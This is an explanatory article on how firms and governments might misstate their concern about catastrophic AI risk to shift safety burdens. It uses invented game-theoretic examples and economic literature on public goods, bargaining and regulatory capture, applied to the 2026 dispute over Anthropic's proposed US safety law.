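# Strategic misrepresentation of beliefs about catastrophic AI risk

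## What does it mean to misrepresent a belief about catastrophic AI risk?

Strategic misrepresentation of beliefs about catastrophic AI risk means stating a belief about that risk that one does not hold, in order to change what others do. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm of similar scale. Firms and governments that negotiate over AI safety have to settle who will bear the burden of reducing that chance, and each knows its own level of concern better than anyone else does. A party may escape part of the burden by understating its concern, or shift more of it onto rivals by overstating its concern.

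On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a US safety law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may outstrip people. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he objected that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small developers cannot. Amodei had already listed regulatory capture among the accusations that Anthropic's advocacy attracts, in September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

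Outsiders cannot settle this dispute by reading the texts. A sincere executive and one who wanted to shut out competitors could have written much the same essay. Sacks's reply would also read the same whether he thinks the danger is slight or thinks it is serious but dislikes the remedy.

The difficulty is private information, which one party knows and others cannot directly check. Developers face this difficulty with one another, and OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Publication does not always help. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, as a step towards a common measure. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, third parties cannot verify the figures because they come from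 OpenAI's internal code. Inspection could in principle solve that problem, but it would help less with beliefs, because an auditor with full access to a model learns what the model does but still has to guess what the chief executive thinks of it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list private information as a cause of miscoordination, deception and conflict. They write mainly about AI agents dealing with one another, but note that such causes are not specific to AI systems.

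### Four things a speaker can misreport

Statements such as "We are very worried" and "the fears are overblown" combine several judgements. A speaker can misreport the probability of a catastrophe, the harm it would do, the cost of preventing it, or what a rival believes about it.

Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters which. Let Δp be the amount by which a safety measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of the measure. For the world as a whole the measure is worth taking if

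Δp × H > C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the measure lowers the probability by one percentage point, that the harm is 1,000 units and that the cost is 6. The expected benefit is 10 units, so the measure passes. Someone who wants to defeat it could claim that the danger is half as likely as he thinks, so that the measure removes only half a percentage point and the benefit drops to 5. He could instead halve the harm, with the same result, or double the cost to 12. Or he could report all of these honestly but claim that a rival does not take the danger seriously and will not follow, so that restraint at home removes only 0.4 of a percentage point, worth 4 units. Any one of these claims is enough to make the measure fail, and a listener who hears only that conclusion cannot tell which claim produced it. Someone who wants a measure to pass can misstate the same estimates in the opposite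 direction.

Amodei's position on a full pause in AI development shows how these judgements get mixed in practice. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (a judgement about rivals), the benefits of AI are great (what would be lost by waiting), and he believes that developers can build it safely (the probability of disaster). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. This is a useful question because the answer would show Amodei's views on the probability of disaster and the losses from waiting, separately from his concern about rivals.

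People who give a probability of catastrophe also need to say what conditions it assumes. Amodei rejects the idea that AI risk has fixed odds, like a roll of dice, and holds that the odds depend on how carefully people build and govern the technology. On that view, "AI can be safe" and "the present race is dangerous" are compatible, since the first describes a careful developer and the second describes the whole field. Two statements by the same person contradict each other only if they assume the same developers, safeguards and period, and critics who accuse an executive of contradiction have often not checked whether they do.

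### Lying, emphasis, error and interest

The plainest case is a lie, such as when an official who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent tells a negotiating partner that it is one per cent. A speaker can also mislead through selective emphasis, choosing true statements to give the audience a belief that the speaker does not share. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large construction projects, covers both in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), where he defines strategic misrepresentation as a tendency to "deliberately and systematically distort or misstate information" for strategic purposes.

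Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). She may well be right about that effect, but the executives' emphasis on existential risk would be strategic misrepresentation only if they rated the present dangers higher than their speeches suggest.

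An honest error is not a misrepresentation, and honest errors about catastrophic AI risk must be common, because the evidence is thin and informed people disagree widely. A forecaster whose estimate turns out to be wrong by a factor of ten has not misrepresented his belief if he reported the figure he believed. The same is true of a person whose interests bias what he sincerely believes, since he would say the same things in private. An executive with a fortune in company shares may find the case for his next model's safety more convincing than he would without them, and a campaigner whose organisation depends on public alarm may find the case for danger more convincing.

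Only lying and selective emphasis are strategic, because only they convey something different from what the speaker believes. This distinction matters for remedies, even though a biased but sincere estimate can mislead listeners as badly as a lie. A penalty for false statements may deter a liar but will not affect someone who believes what he says. Disclosure of internal papers would show whether a speaker had lied or was sincere.

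Misrepresentation is harder to identify in an organisation, such as a firm or a ministry, because its members can hold different beliefs. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their own outlet, Axios, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If a chief executive sounded calmer than his staff, that would show disagreement within the firm, but it would show misrepresentation only if he, or the people who approved his words, shared the staff's view. Anthropic's public and internal accounts partly agree. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei confirmed some of the reporting, including a later release schedule for the firm's frontier models.

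### Who would pay for safety

A safety burden is any disadvantage that someone bears to reduce catastrophic AI risk, such as delay, testing, audits, liability or limits on training. Misreporting is worthwhile only because such burdens exist and fall unevenly.

Delay hurts the developer that waits and the customers and patients who would have used the product sooner. Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next frontier system by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading US firms are rarely more than a few months apart, as Bloomberg reported in The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model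 to build the next one. A legally required delay that applies to every firm sets each one back less against its competitors than a delay it takes alone, though it would presumably most affect firms whose own models already do much of their research.

Testing and audits take staff time, computing power and access to confidential systems. The developer pays for most of this, and taxpayers pay where a public agency does the work. Much of the cost is the same for small firms as for large ones, which is the basis of Sacks's objection. Amodei's plan would add embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees. Admitting them exposes a lab's trade secrets, which thezvi gives as a reason the labs have not delivered the full access they promised.

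Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Getting a licence involves paperwork and delay, but a firm that is refused one may lose its whole investment. Amodei's proposal is close to licensing, since public agencies or authorised third parties could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Liability shifts losses from victims to the developer at fault after harm has occurred. Amodei wants to keep injured parties' existing right to sue, alongside new regulation. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, or leave nobody to bring a suit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore considers requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks. Developers would pay premiums before any harm occurred, and insurers would enforce minimum precautions.

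Compute limits restrict the chips or computing power that developers may use. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict the richest developers first, while export controls burden other companies. Amodei and OpenAI both back three bills now before Congress, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. That ban would directly hurt Nvidia and its Chinese customers, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

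The benefit, in contrast, goes to everyone. Risk reduction is a public good, because it reaches people whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's safety does not use up another's. If one developer's caution averts a catastrophe, its rivals survive too, as do countries with no AI industry. If the invented measure that costs 6 units and yields 10 benefits ten countries equally, each gains 1 unit. A country that pays for the measure alone ends up 5 units worse off, while the other nine each gain 1 without paying. All ten would like the measure to go ahead, but each would like another to pay. Economists call it free-riding when someone enjoys a shared benefit and leaves the cost to others, and professing a lack of concern is a convenient excuse for it.

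The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the real-world version of this problem, in which many of the potential harms fall on third parties, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones, and countries may hold back if they think others are not taking comparable steps. Developers do have a private reason to pay for some safety work, such as keeping customers' data secure, because it makes their models easier to sell. By contrast, Amodei described Anthropic's research into what goes on inside AI models to the Council on Foreign Relations as "a public good that benefits everyone", and said the firm published the results so that others could benefit too.

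### Motive and proof

Uneven costs and a shared benefit give both firms and governments reasons to misreport, in either direction.

| | Understates its concern | Overstates its concern |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | To avoid rules that would delay its products and reduce its profits | To bring in rules whose fixed costs smaller rivals cannot carry |
| Government | To keep its own AI industry growing while other states pay for caution | To persuade a rival state to slow down while its own developers catch up |

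Versions of all four motives appear in published work and commentary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that future profits give AI companies an incentive to resist some regulation, and that states compete over AI for economic and strategic gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the top AI companies were building a wall around their sector and "using the safety as the reason". President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, which makes sense only if China would gain from American caution.

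A single actor can have incentives both to overstate and to understate AI risk. Anthropic sells AI models, so strict rules could cost it money, but it is also large enough that the same rules might protect it from new competitors. A critic can therefore attribute its warnings to a desire for that protection and its reassurances to a desire to avoid strict rules. Because self-interest could explain whatever the company says, it can't show that any particular statement was insincere.

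Showing that someone misreported a belief requires evidence that their private belief differs from their public one, such as an internal memo, sworn testimony, a message to a colleague, or a confidential risk estimate that contradicts the published figure. A motive to misreport, however plausible, is not evidence of misreporting.

Researchers in another field have used statistics to infer lying. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found the cost estimates systematically misleading. It concluded that error could not explain the underestimates and that lying explained them best. The argument against simple error is strong, because simple mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost. But sincere optimism also errs in one direction, and Flyvbjerg's later overview accepts that cognitive bias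 probably plays some part alongside politics. The overview also draws on insiders, including the architect Jean Nouvel, who says that politicians publish a project's real price where and when it suits them. Such testimony bears directly on what someone knew and held back.

Statistics can't show whether people have misrepresented their beliefs about catastrophic AI risk, because there is no series of AI catastrophes to compare with the forecasts, as there are final costs to compare with the estimates for finished railways. The remaining evidence comes from documents and witnesses, and it needs careful reading. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps another as its own policy. He takes this as a sign that the firm will file one version for the law and another "for real". Two such documents could show that a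 firm makes different promises to different readers, but they could show that it had misrepresented a belief only if they contained different estimates of the same risk.

The standard also protects people who play down the danger. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Trump by phone that he agreed there had been too much alarm about AI. Nvidia sells the chips that the leading models run on, and it might sell fewer if the industry slowed down. That gives Huang a motive to play down the danger, but it isn't evidence of what he believes.

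## When does it pay to understate concern?

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson explained why people have a reason to hide how much they want a public good. A citizen who pretends not to want national defence still gets the same defence as his neighbours, and if his taxes depend on what he says he wants, he pays less for it. The same pretence wouldn't help him with a private good such as bread, because he would have to go without it. Samuelson wrote that it is therefore "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) quoted the passage in its account of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that work even when people have private information.

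False signals do damage because a government needs true ones to decide how much of a public good to provide. Everyone shares the same army, so the government has to add up what a larger one would be worth to each citizen and compare the total with the cost. If citizens understate the value to them, the total comes out too low. J. Daniel Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson raised the idea of indoctrinating people to report honestly but offered no workable method.

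Stephen Enke, an early critic of Samuelson, objected that most government services are not pure public goods, since extra drivers on a highway leave less room for the rest. Samuelson agreed that he had described an extreme case. AI safety is also only partly a public good, since customers reward some of it, such as data security. A developer therefore loses less by claiming no interest in preventing a catastrophe that would hit everyone than by claiming no interest in data security.

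Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found a similar problem in bargaining between states. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, and he asked what stops rational leaders from finding it. His two main answers are that states cannot always bind themselves to keep a bargain, and that leaders have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own strength and willingness to fight. Sharing this information would let them find the settlement, but each also wants the settlement to favour its own side.

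Fearon's model has two states. State A seizes some of what the two are disputing, and state B either accepts the loss or fights. A does not know how costly B would find a war. Taking more leaves A better off if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. Under broad conditions, A's best choice carries some risk of war. Fearon then lets B announce beforehand what it would fight for. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined whether it was or not, so A would learn nothing from the announcement. He gives the example of July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they knew Russia had a reason to make them whether or not it meant them. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

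Fearon's states often exaggerate their resolve for much the same reason that Samuelson's citizens play down their interest. A government that says it is ready to fight and one that says it is not much worried about AI are both claiming that they could manage without a deal.

### A joint safety programme

An invented example shows how understating concern can do harm. Two states are considering a joint programme to reduce catastrophic AI risk, at a cost of 12 units. The programme's value to each state is either 10 or 4, with equal probability and independent of its value to the other. Each state knows only its own value, which economists call its type, and reports either 10 or 4. If the reports add up to at least 12, the programme goes ahead and the states split the cost in proportion to their reports.

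One report of 10 is therefore enough. If both states report 10, each pays 6. If one reports 10 and the other reports 4, the first pays 10/14 of the cost, or 8.57, and the second pays 3.43. If both report 4, the total is only 8 and the programme fails. The outcomes for a concerned state, one that really values the programme at 10, are as follows.

| Its own report | The other state reports 10 | The other state reports 4 |
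|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pays 6, gains 4 | Pays 8.57, gains 1.43 |
| 4 | Pays 3.43, gains 6.57 | Programme fails, gains 0 |

Suppose the other state is honest, so that it reports 10 half the time. The concerned state can then expect

honesty: ½ × 4 + ½ × 1.43 = 2.71

reporting 4: ½ × 6.57 + ½ × 0 = 3.29

and it does better by understating. A state that values the programme at 4 has no such temptation to lie, since a report of 10 would make it pay at least 6 for something worth 4.

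If every concerned state understated, however, no programme would ever go ahead, and a concerned state could then do better by telling the truth, which would gain it 1.43 instead of nothing. The stable outcome lies in between. In an equilibrium, neither state can do better by changing its own behaviour while the other's stays the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both states behave alike, a concerned state is honest with some probability h. The other state then reports 10 with probability q = h/2, because it is concerned only half the time. A concerned state will mix honesty with understatement only if both pay equally well:

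4q + 1.43(1 − q) = 6.57q

This gives q = 0.357 and h = 0.714, so concerned states are honest about 71% of the time. The result makes sense even if states don't choose at random, as long as each is unsure what the other will do and these are the right odds.

The programme is worth its cost if at least one state is concerned, which happens in 75% of cases. Both are concerned in 25% of cases, and the programme then fails only if both understate their concern. The probability of that is 0.286 × 0.286, or 8.2%, so these failures make up 2.0% of all cases. Just one state is concerned in another 50% of cases, and the programme then fails if that state understates, which it does 28.6% of the time. These failures make up a further 14.3% of all cases. In total, the programme fails in 16.3% of all cases because of understatement, or about 22% of the cases where it is worth its cost. A concerned state's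 expected gain is also 2.35, instead of the 2.71 it would be if both states were honest.

There is also an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one state is always honest and the other always reports 4. A concerned state expects 1.43 in the honest role and 3.29 in the other, and a third of worthwhile programmes fail. Each state would therefore like to be known as indifferent before talks begin, because its partner would then have to choose between paying most of the cost and having no programme.

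These losses are serious, but 78% of the worthwhile programmes in the example still go ahead, even though every concerned state has a motive to consider understating. *Free Riding and Collective Action* distinguishes the textbook claim that people will undersupply public goods from the stronger claim that they will not supply some of them at all. The example fits the textbook claim. It also fits an objection to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* that his conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

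### Exemptions, payments and unnecessary rules

In negotiations, a government is more likely to state conditions than to report a number. It may say that it sees little danger and will join an agreement only if the others pay it or exempt it from some duty. Slechten notes in *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information* that countries may understate what an agreement is worth to them, or exaggerate what it would cost them, to leave more of the burden to others. Such payments have precedents, including the Montreal Protocol's fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

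Suppose that joining an AI agreement would cost a state 8 units. If it values the agreement at 10, it would join unpaid and gain 2. If it values the agreement at 4, it needs a payment of 4 to break even. A more concerned state can therefore pretend to be less concerned, collect the 4 and gain 6. Its partner, which would gain 10 from having it join, must decide whether to believe it. Paying leaves the partner with 6 for certain, while refusing leaves it with 10 if the state was bluffing and nothing if it was not, so refusing is better once the chance of a bluff exceeds 60%. Like Fearon's state A, a partner that refuses is holding out for better terms at the risk of losing the deal. If the state really was less concerned, it stays out, even though its joining would have been worth more to the two of them than it cost.

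A government could value an exemption from inspections as much as money. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that governments that believe more strongly in large-scale AI risk would care less about preserving their sovereignty. He draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where he thinks fear of war led states to accept international inspections that they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. If he is right, a government that wants lighter inspections has a reason to sound less worried than it is.

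Unlike the two states, a firm that tells a regulator a rule is unnecessary may not want the rule to succeed at all. Suppose that complying with a rule costs a firm 6 units and makes each of the ten firms in its industry safer by 1 unit. If the rule binds only that firm, it pays 6 for a benefit of 1, so it would like to stop the rule even if it privately shares the regulator's fears. If the rule binds all ten, the firm gets 10 units of safety for 6, so it is better off with the rule. It would do best if it alone were exempt, because it would get 9 units of safety with no compliance costs. A worried firm would therefore gain by convincing the regulator that its own models are safe, but it would harm itself by convincing the regulator that the whole industry is safe.

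Every firm can make that argument. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, an introduction to the 2007 economics prize, makes the equivalent point about pollution. If a company claims that its costs of cutting emissions are high, regulators have to restrict it to a low level of activity, or all companies will claim high costs. An AI regulator that exempted any firm that called its models harmless could expect all ten firms to do so.

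### When understating backfires

The most direct danger of understating concern is that the agreement fails. In the joint programme, a concerned state that understates saves 2.57 units if its partner reports 10 and loses 1.43 if its partner reports 4. Understating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the partner reports 10 is above about 36%. A state that suspects its partner is unconcerned or also understating should tell the truth.

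The more a state fears a catastrophe, the less this gamble is worth taking. If it valued the programme at 20 and could still report only 10 or 4, it would expect 12.71 from reporting 10 and 8.29 from reporting 4. Against an honest partner, any state that values the programme above about 11 would rather report 10. A state that values it at 20 would still have a reason to report 10 rather than 20, because 10 is enough to get the programme built. An official who truly believes that AI may kill everyone is thus more likely to understate the danger than to deny it altogether, at least where denying it could prevent the agreement.

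A well-informed government that says the danger is slight may also persuade its partner that the programme is worth less than the partner thought. If the chance that the partner reports 10 then falls from 50% to 25%, the understating state expects only 1.64, compared with the 2.71 it would expect from honesty.

A rival might also respond by racing. If it thinks the other state is unworried, it will expect no restraint from that state and have less reason to hold back itself. Against an honest partner, understating gains a concerned state only 0.57 units, so even a one-in-ten chance of provoking a race that leaves it 6 units worse off would cancel the gain. The harm could be much greater if the race led to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to states racing towards superintelligence and argues that there is a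 significant risk of pre-emptive war. The post puts more weight on the inability to make binding commitments than on private information, but professing a lack of concern would do little to reassure a rival about either.

Staff and voters hear public denials as well. According to Finke, public support for limits on AI development looks plausible in the United States and Britain, though there is little data for most countries. Voters who want limits may turn against a government that plays down the danger to get better terms abroad. The Axios reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that many employees at both firms are already alarmed. If a firm with alarmed employees told a regulator that there was nothing to worry about, some of them might resign or tell the regulator otherwise. A denial in a closed meeting carries less of this risk than one in a speech.

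### What the example assumes

Above all, the example assumes that a state's burden rises with the concern it reports. If each state paid 6 whatever it reported, a concerned state would save nothing by reporting 4, and it would lose the programme half the time if its partner were honest. But a state that values the programme at 4 would rather stay out than pay 6. It is harder to design a rule that removes the incentive to understate concern and also keeps such states in.

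The other assumptions are less central, but each could change the figures. The two states meet only once, but Fearon accepts that announcements can carry information when states deal with each other often enough to build reputations. Both states know the odds, and neither has any outside evidence of what the other believes. Both keep their promises once the programme starts. Each state also acts as a single person, which leaves out the staff and voters who may punish a denial.

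How much a state's burden rises with the concern it reports depends on the agreement. Finke's comparison with nuclear inspections suggests that worried states accept heavier burdens, and a state that asks for payment is certainly using its apparent lack of concern as leverage. A cap on the largest training runs, however, restricts the developers with the most computing power whatever they say about the risk. A government whose developers are far below the cap has little to gain by sounding calm, and might do better by sounding alarmed.

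## When does it pay to overstate concern?

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens for a large firm that shares a market with many small ones. They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive competitors out, losing money in the short run for speculative later gains. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if every rival survives, because firms with higher costs produce less, which lets the large firm raise its price or its market share. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

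The strategy pays if the market price rises by more than the large firm's own average cost. With the large firm's output held constant, Salop and Scheffman's condition implies that

price rise = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs rivals to make one more unit, σ is the large firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. Suppose that a rule adds 10 to rivals' costs per unit, the large firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 1. The price then rises by 5, and the large firm gains if the rule adds less than 5 to its own average cost. If customers are twice as ready to stop buying, the price rises by only 3.3.

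This condition does not depend on the size of the danger. A rule that made nobody safer could meet it, but a firm that wanted such a rule would still need to give the regulator a reason to adopt it.

### A leader and an entrant

Salop and Scheffman's formula deals with costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most of the early theory also dealt with such costs. But Sacks's objection is about fixed costs, and a fixed cost can help a large firm even when the firm pays as much as its rival.

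In an invented example, a leading AI firm earns 200 and an entrant earns 30. A safety rule costs each of them 40. The entrant would lose money by staying, so it leaves, and the leader gains 50 from weaker competition.

| | Leader's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 | 30 |
| Rule, if the entrant stayed | 160 | −10 |
| Rule, once the entrant leaves | 210 | 0 |

The leader is 10 units better off with the rule, so it favours the rule even if it thinks the risk is zero. It would oppose the rule if weaker competition were worth less than 40 units to it, unless it also cared about the risk.

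The result depends on the entrant leaving. If the entrant earned 50 instead of 30, it could pay for compliance and stay, and the leader would be left with 160. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) models two firms that both stay in business while climate rules raise their costs per unit. A firm in her model gains from stricter rules only if they raise its costs less than half as much as its rival's, so at most one of the two can gain. She gives the example of Xcel Energy, which opposed a renewable energy standard in Colorado in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard was a far greater burden on competitors that had older gas plants, and it joined a successful campaign for a stricter one in 2007.

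In the invented example, a regulator learns little from hearing who supports the rule. The leader values the reduction in risk at b, and it supports the rule if b plus its gain of 50 from weaker competition exceeds its cost of 40. That is true even if the leader is unconcerned about the risk and b is zero. The entrant loses its whole profit of 30, so it opposes the rule unless it values the reduction in risk at more than 30. If the leader's gain from weaker competition were only 30, its support would be more informative, because it would show that b was above 10.

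A leader can support a rule for profit without misrepresenting its beliefs. It is tempted to misrepresent them because the regulator also has to consider everyone else. Suppose the leader's extra 50 comes entirely from higher prices. Customers then lose at least 50 and the entrant loses 30, while the leader gains a net 10, for a combined loss of at least 70 before counting any reduction in risk. A leader that privately believes the reduction is worth 20 to society would still want the regulator to believe it is worth more than 70.

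### Firms that ask for regulation

Well before anyone proposed AI safety rules, economists had noticed firms seeking regulation. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry by new competitors. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Stigler argued that they had not sought a cash subsidy because they would have had to share it with every new refiner. The official justification for the quotas was national defence, but he pointed out that a tariff would have served that purpose more economically, because the Treasury would have kept the profits.

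Stigler also examined American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long enough that trucks competed less, and where the roads were better. A regulator concerned only with road damage would also have considered road quality. But such concern can hardly explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railway.

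Both public and private interests appear in Stigler's own evidence, and according to a critique in ProMarket, he "overclaims" in his most famous line. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the more moderate view of the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. So if a leading AI company profited from a safety rule, that would not prove the rule was unnecessary.

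When the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed US regulations in 1976, he found that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this by analogy with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they shut the legal competition. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can use in public, so the bootleggers don't have to lie or even speak. Similarly, a self-interested firm could profit from other people's sincere warnings about AI without adding any of its own.

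Sometimes the bootlegger makes the moral argument himself. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) describes how American corn growers, when Congress threatened their ethanol subsidy, defended it as a remedy for global warming. It also suggests looking at the details of a rule. Bootleggers benefit from a ban on Sunday sales but not from a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle treats stricter standards for new plants, and exemptions for existing ones, as signs that both bootleggers and Baptists are involved. By the same reasoning, an AI rule that required tests of every new developer's models but exempted those already on sale would deserve more suspicion than one that required tests of all models of equal capability.

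The pesticide industry offers some of the best evidence that firms invoke danger for profit. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once been the only company to sell. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit*, explains that banning an old product whose patent has expired removes cheap generic versions and makes room for a newer, patented one. Her data cover 1996 to 2015 (Princeton University, *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, 2019). Even after she controlled for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in food residue limits. She also found companies lobbying for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. This is strong evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that the companies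 privately thought the old products were safe.

A warning can be true even when it is profitable to give. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, came to support an international ban on these chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. The hole in the layer was real, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, since CFCs were becoming less profitable and the ban promised better markets for substitutes.

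AI developers might also want common rules because they are afraid. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each firm may prefer a slower race but be unable to slow down alone. More competitors make the race riskier in this model, so a frightened leader might even welcome the entrant's departure for the sake of safety.

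### Freezes and frontier limits

Governments can also use safety rules to hold rivals back, but which rule they want depends on their position in the race. Suppose a single number measures a state's AI capability, with the leader at 100 and the laggard at 70. The table shows where they might be in a few years under a freeze, which holds each state at its present level, and under a frontier limit, which caps both at 100.

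| | Leader | Laggard | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, laggard catching up | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| No limit, leader pulling away | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Freeze at present capability | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Frontier limit at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the two states care only about the leader's advantage, the frontier limit is always the laggard's favorite option and the leader's least favorite, because it stops the leader while the laggard catches up. A leader whose advantage would otherwise shrink from 30 to 10 prefers a freeze, which preserves the whole 30. A leader that expects to pull away prefers no limit, and the laggard would then accept even a freeze. If the leading state's government suddenly starts to favor a freeze, it may therefore have become more afraid of AI or more afraid of losing its lead.

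Both governments can present their preferred rule as a response to danger. The leader can say that the world is unsafe if more countries acquire systems as powerful as its own, which justifies stopping the laggard at 70. The laggard can say that the danger lies in systems more powerful than any yet built, which justifies stopping the leader at 100 and leaving its own developers alone. Either argument may be correct. A government that wanted to mislead could misreport the capability level at which the risk begins, without exaggerating the overall risk.

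Yandle accuses the European Union of something similar over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The treaty's trading scheme would have let American firms meet their obligations cheaply by buying emission reductions abroad. In his view, the EU opposed trading on those terms because it wanted the treaty to raise costs for its American rivals.

### Investors and budgets

Some speakers may exaggerate a danger without wanting any regulation. A developer that calls its technology a threat to humanity also implies that the technology is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Suppose an investor thinks a firm has a 5% chance of becoming worth 2,000 units and will otherwise be worth nothing. The firm is worth 100 units to him. If its warnings convince him that its systems are more powerful than he thought, and he raises the chance to 10%, its value to him doubles to 200.

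The same warnings may convince an investor that a catastrophe is more likely, but that gives him little reason to pay less for the shares. A catastrophe would harm him whether he owned them or not, and his investment is probably too small to affect the odds. In a University of Chicago article (2026), Dziuda similarly says that developers may as well race if a disaster would hit them anyway.

Public bodies can sometimes get larger budgets by overstating a risk. Suppose a legislature gives a safety agency 10 units of funding for every percentage point of risk the agency reports. An agency that believes the risk is 2% receives 20 units if it is honest and 50 if it reports 5%. If the legislature expected this exaggeration, it could divide every report by 2.5, but an honest agency would then receive only 8 units, so even an official who dislikes exaggerating would have a reason to do it.

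The risk of blame also gives officials a reason to overstate concern. Yandle assumed that regulators try to minimise what they themselves stand to lose, including from making a mistake. An official who dismissed a danger that then became real would look negligent, while one who warned of a disaster that never came could say the precautions had worked.

### What limits exaggeration

The leader in the invented example gains only 10 units from the rule, so a fairly small setback would cancel the gain. If compliance cost 50 instead of 40, it would gain nothing. Its warnings might also persuade the government to go further and ban its product, leaving it with no profit. If the chance of a ban is q, the leader's expected profit is 210 × (1 − q), which is below its present 200 when q is more than about 5%.

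The government might instead exempt small firms. The leader would then pay 40 while the entrant stayed in the market, and the leader's profit would fall to 160. A one-in-five chance of this exemption is enough to cancel the expected gain. Small firms do have political influence. Stigler found that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Even without a formal exemption, public pressure can fall mainly on big companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models a market in which dominant firms face more scrutiny over safety than new ones, which makes it easier for new firms to enter.

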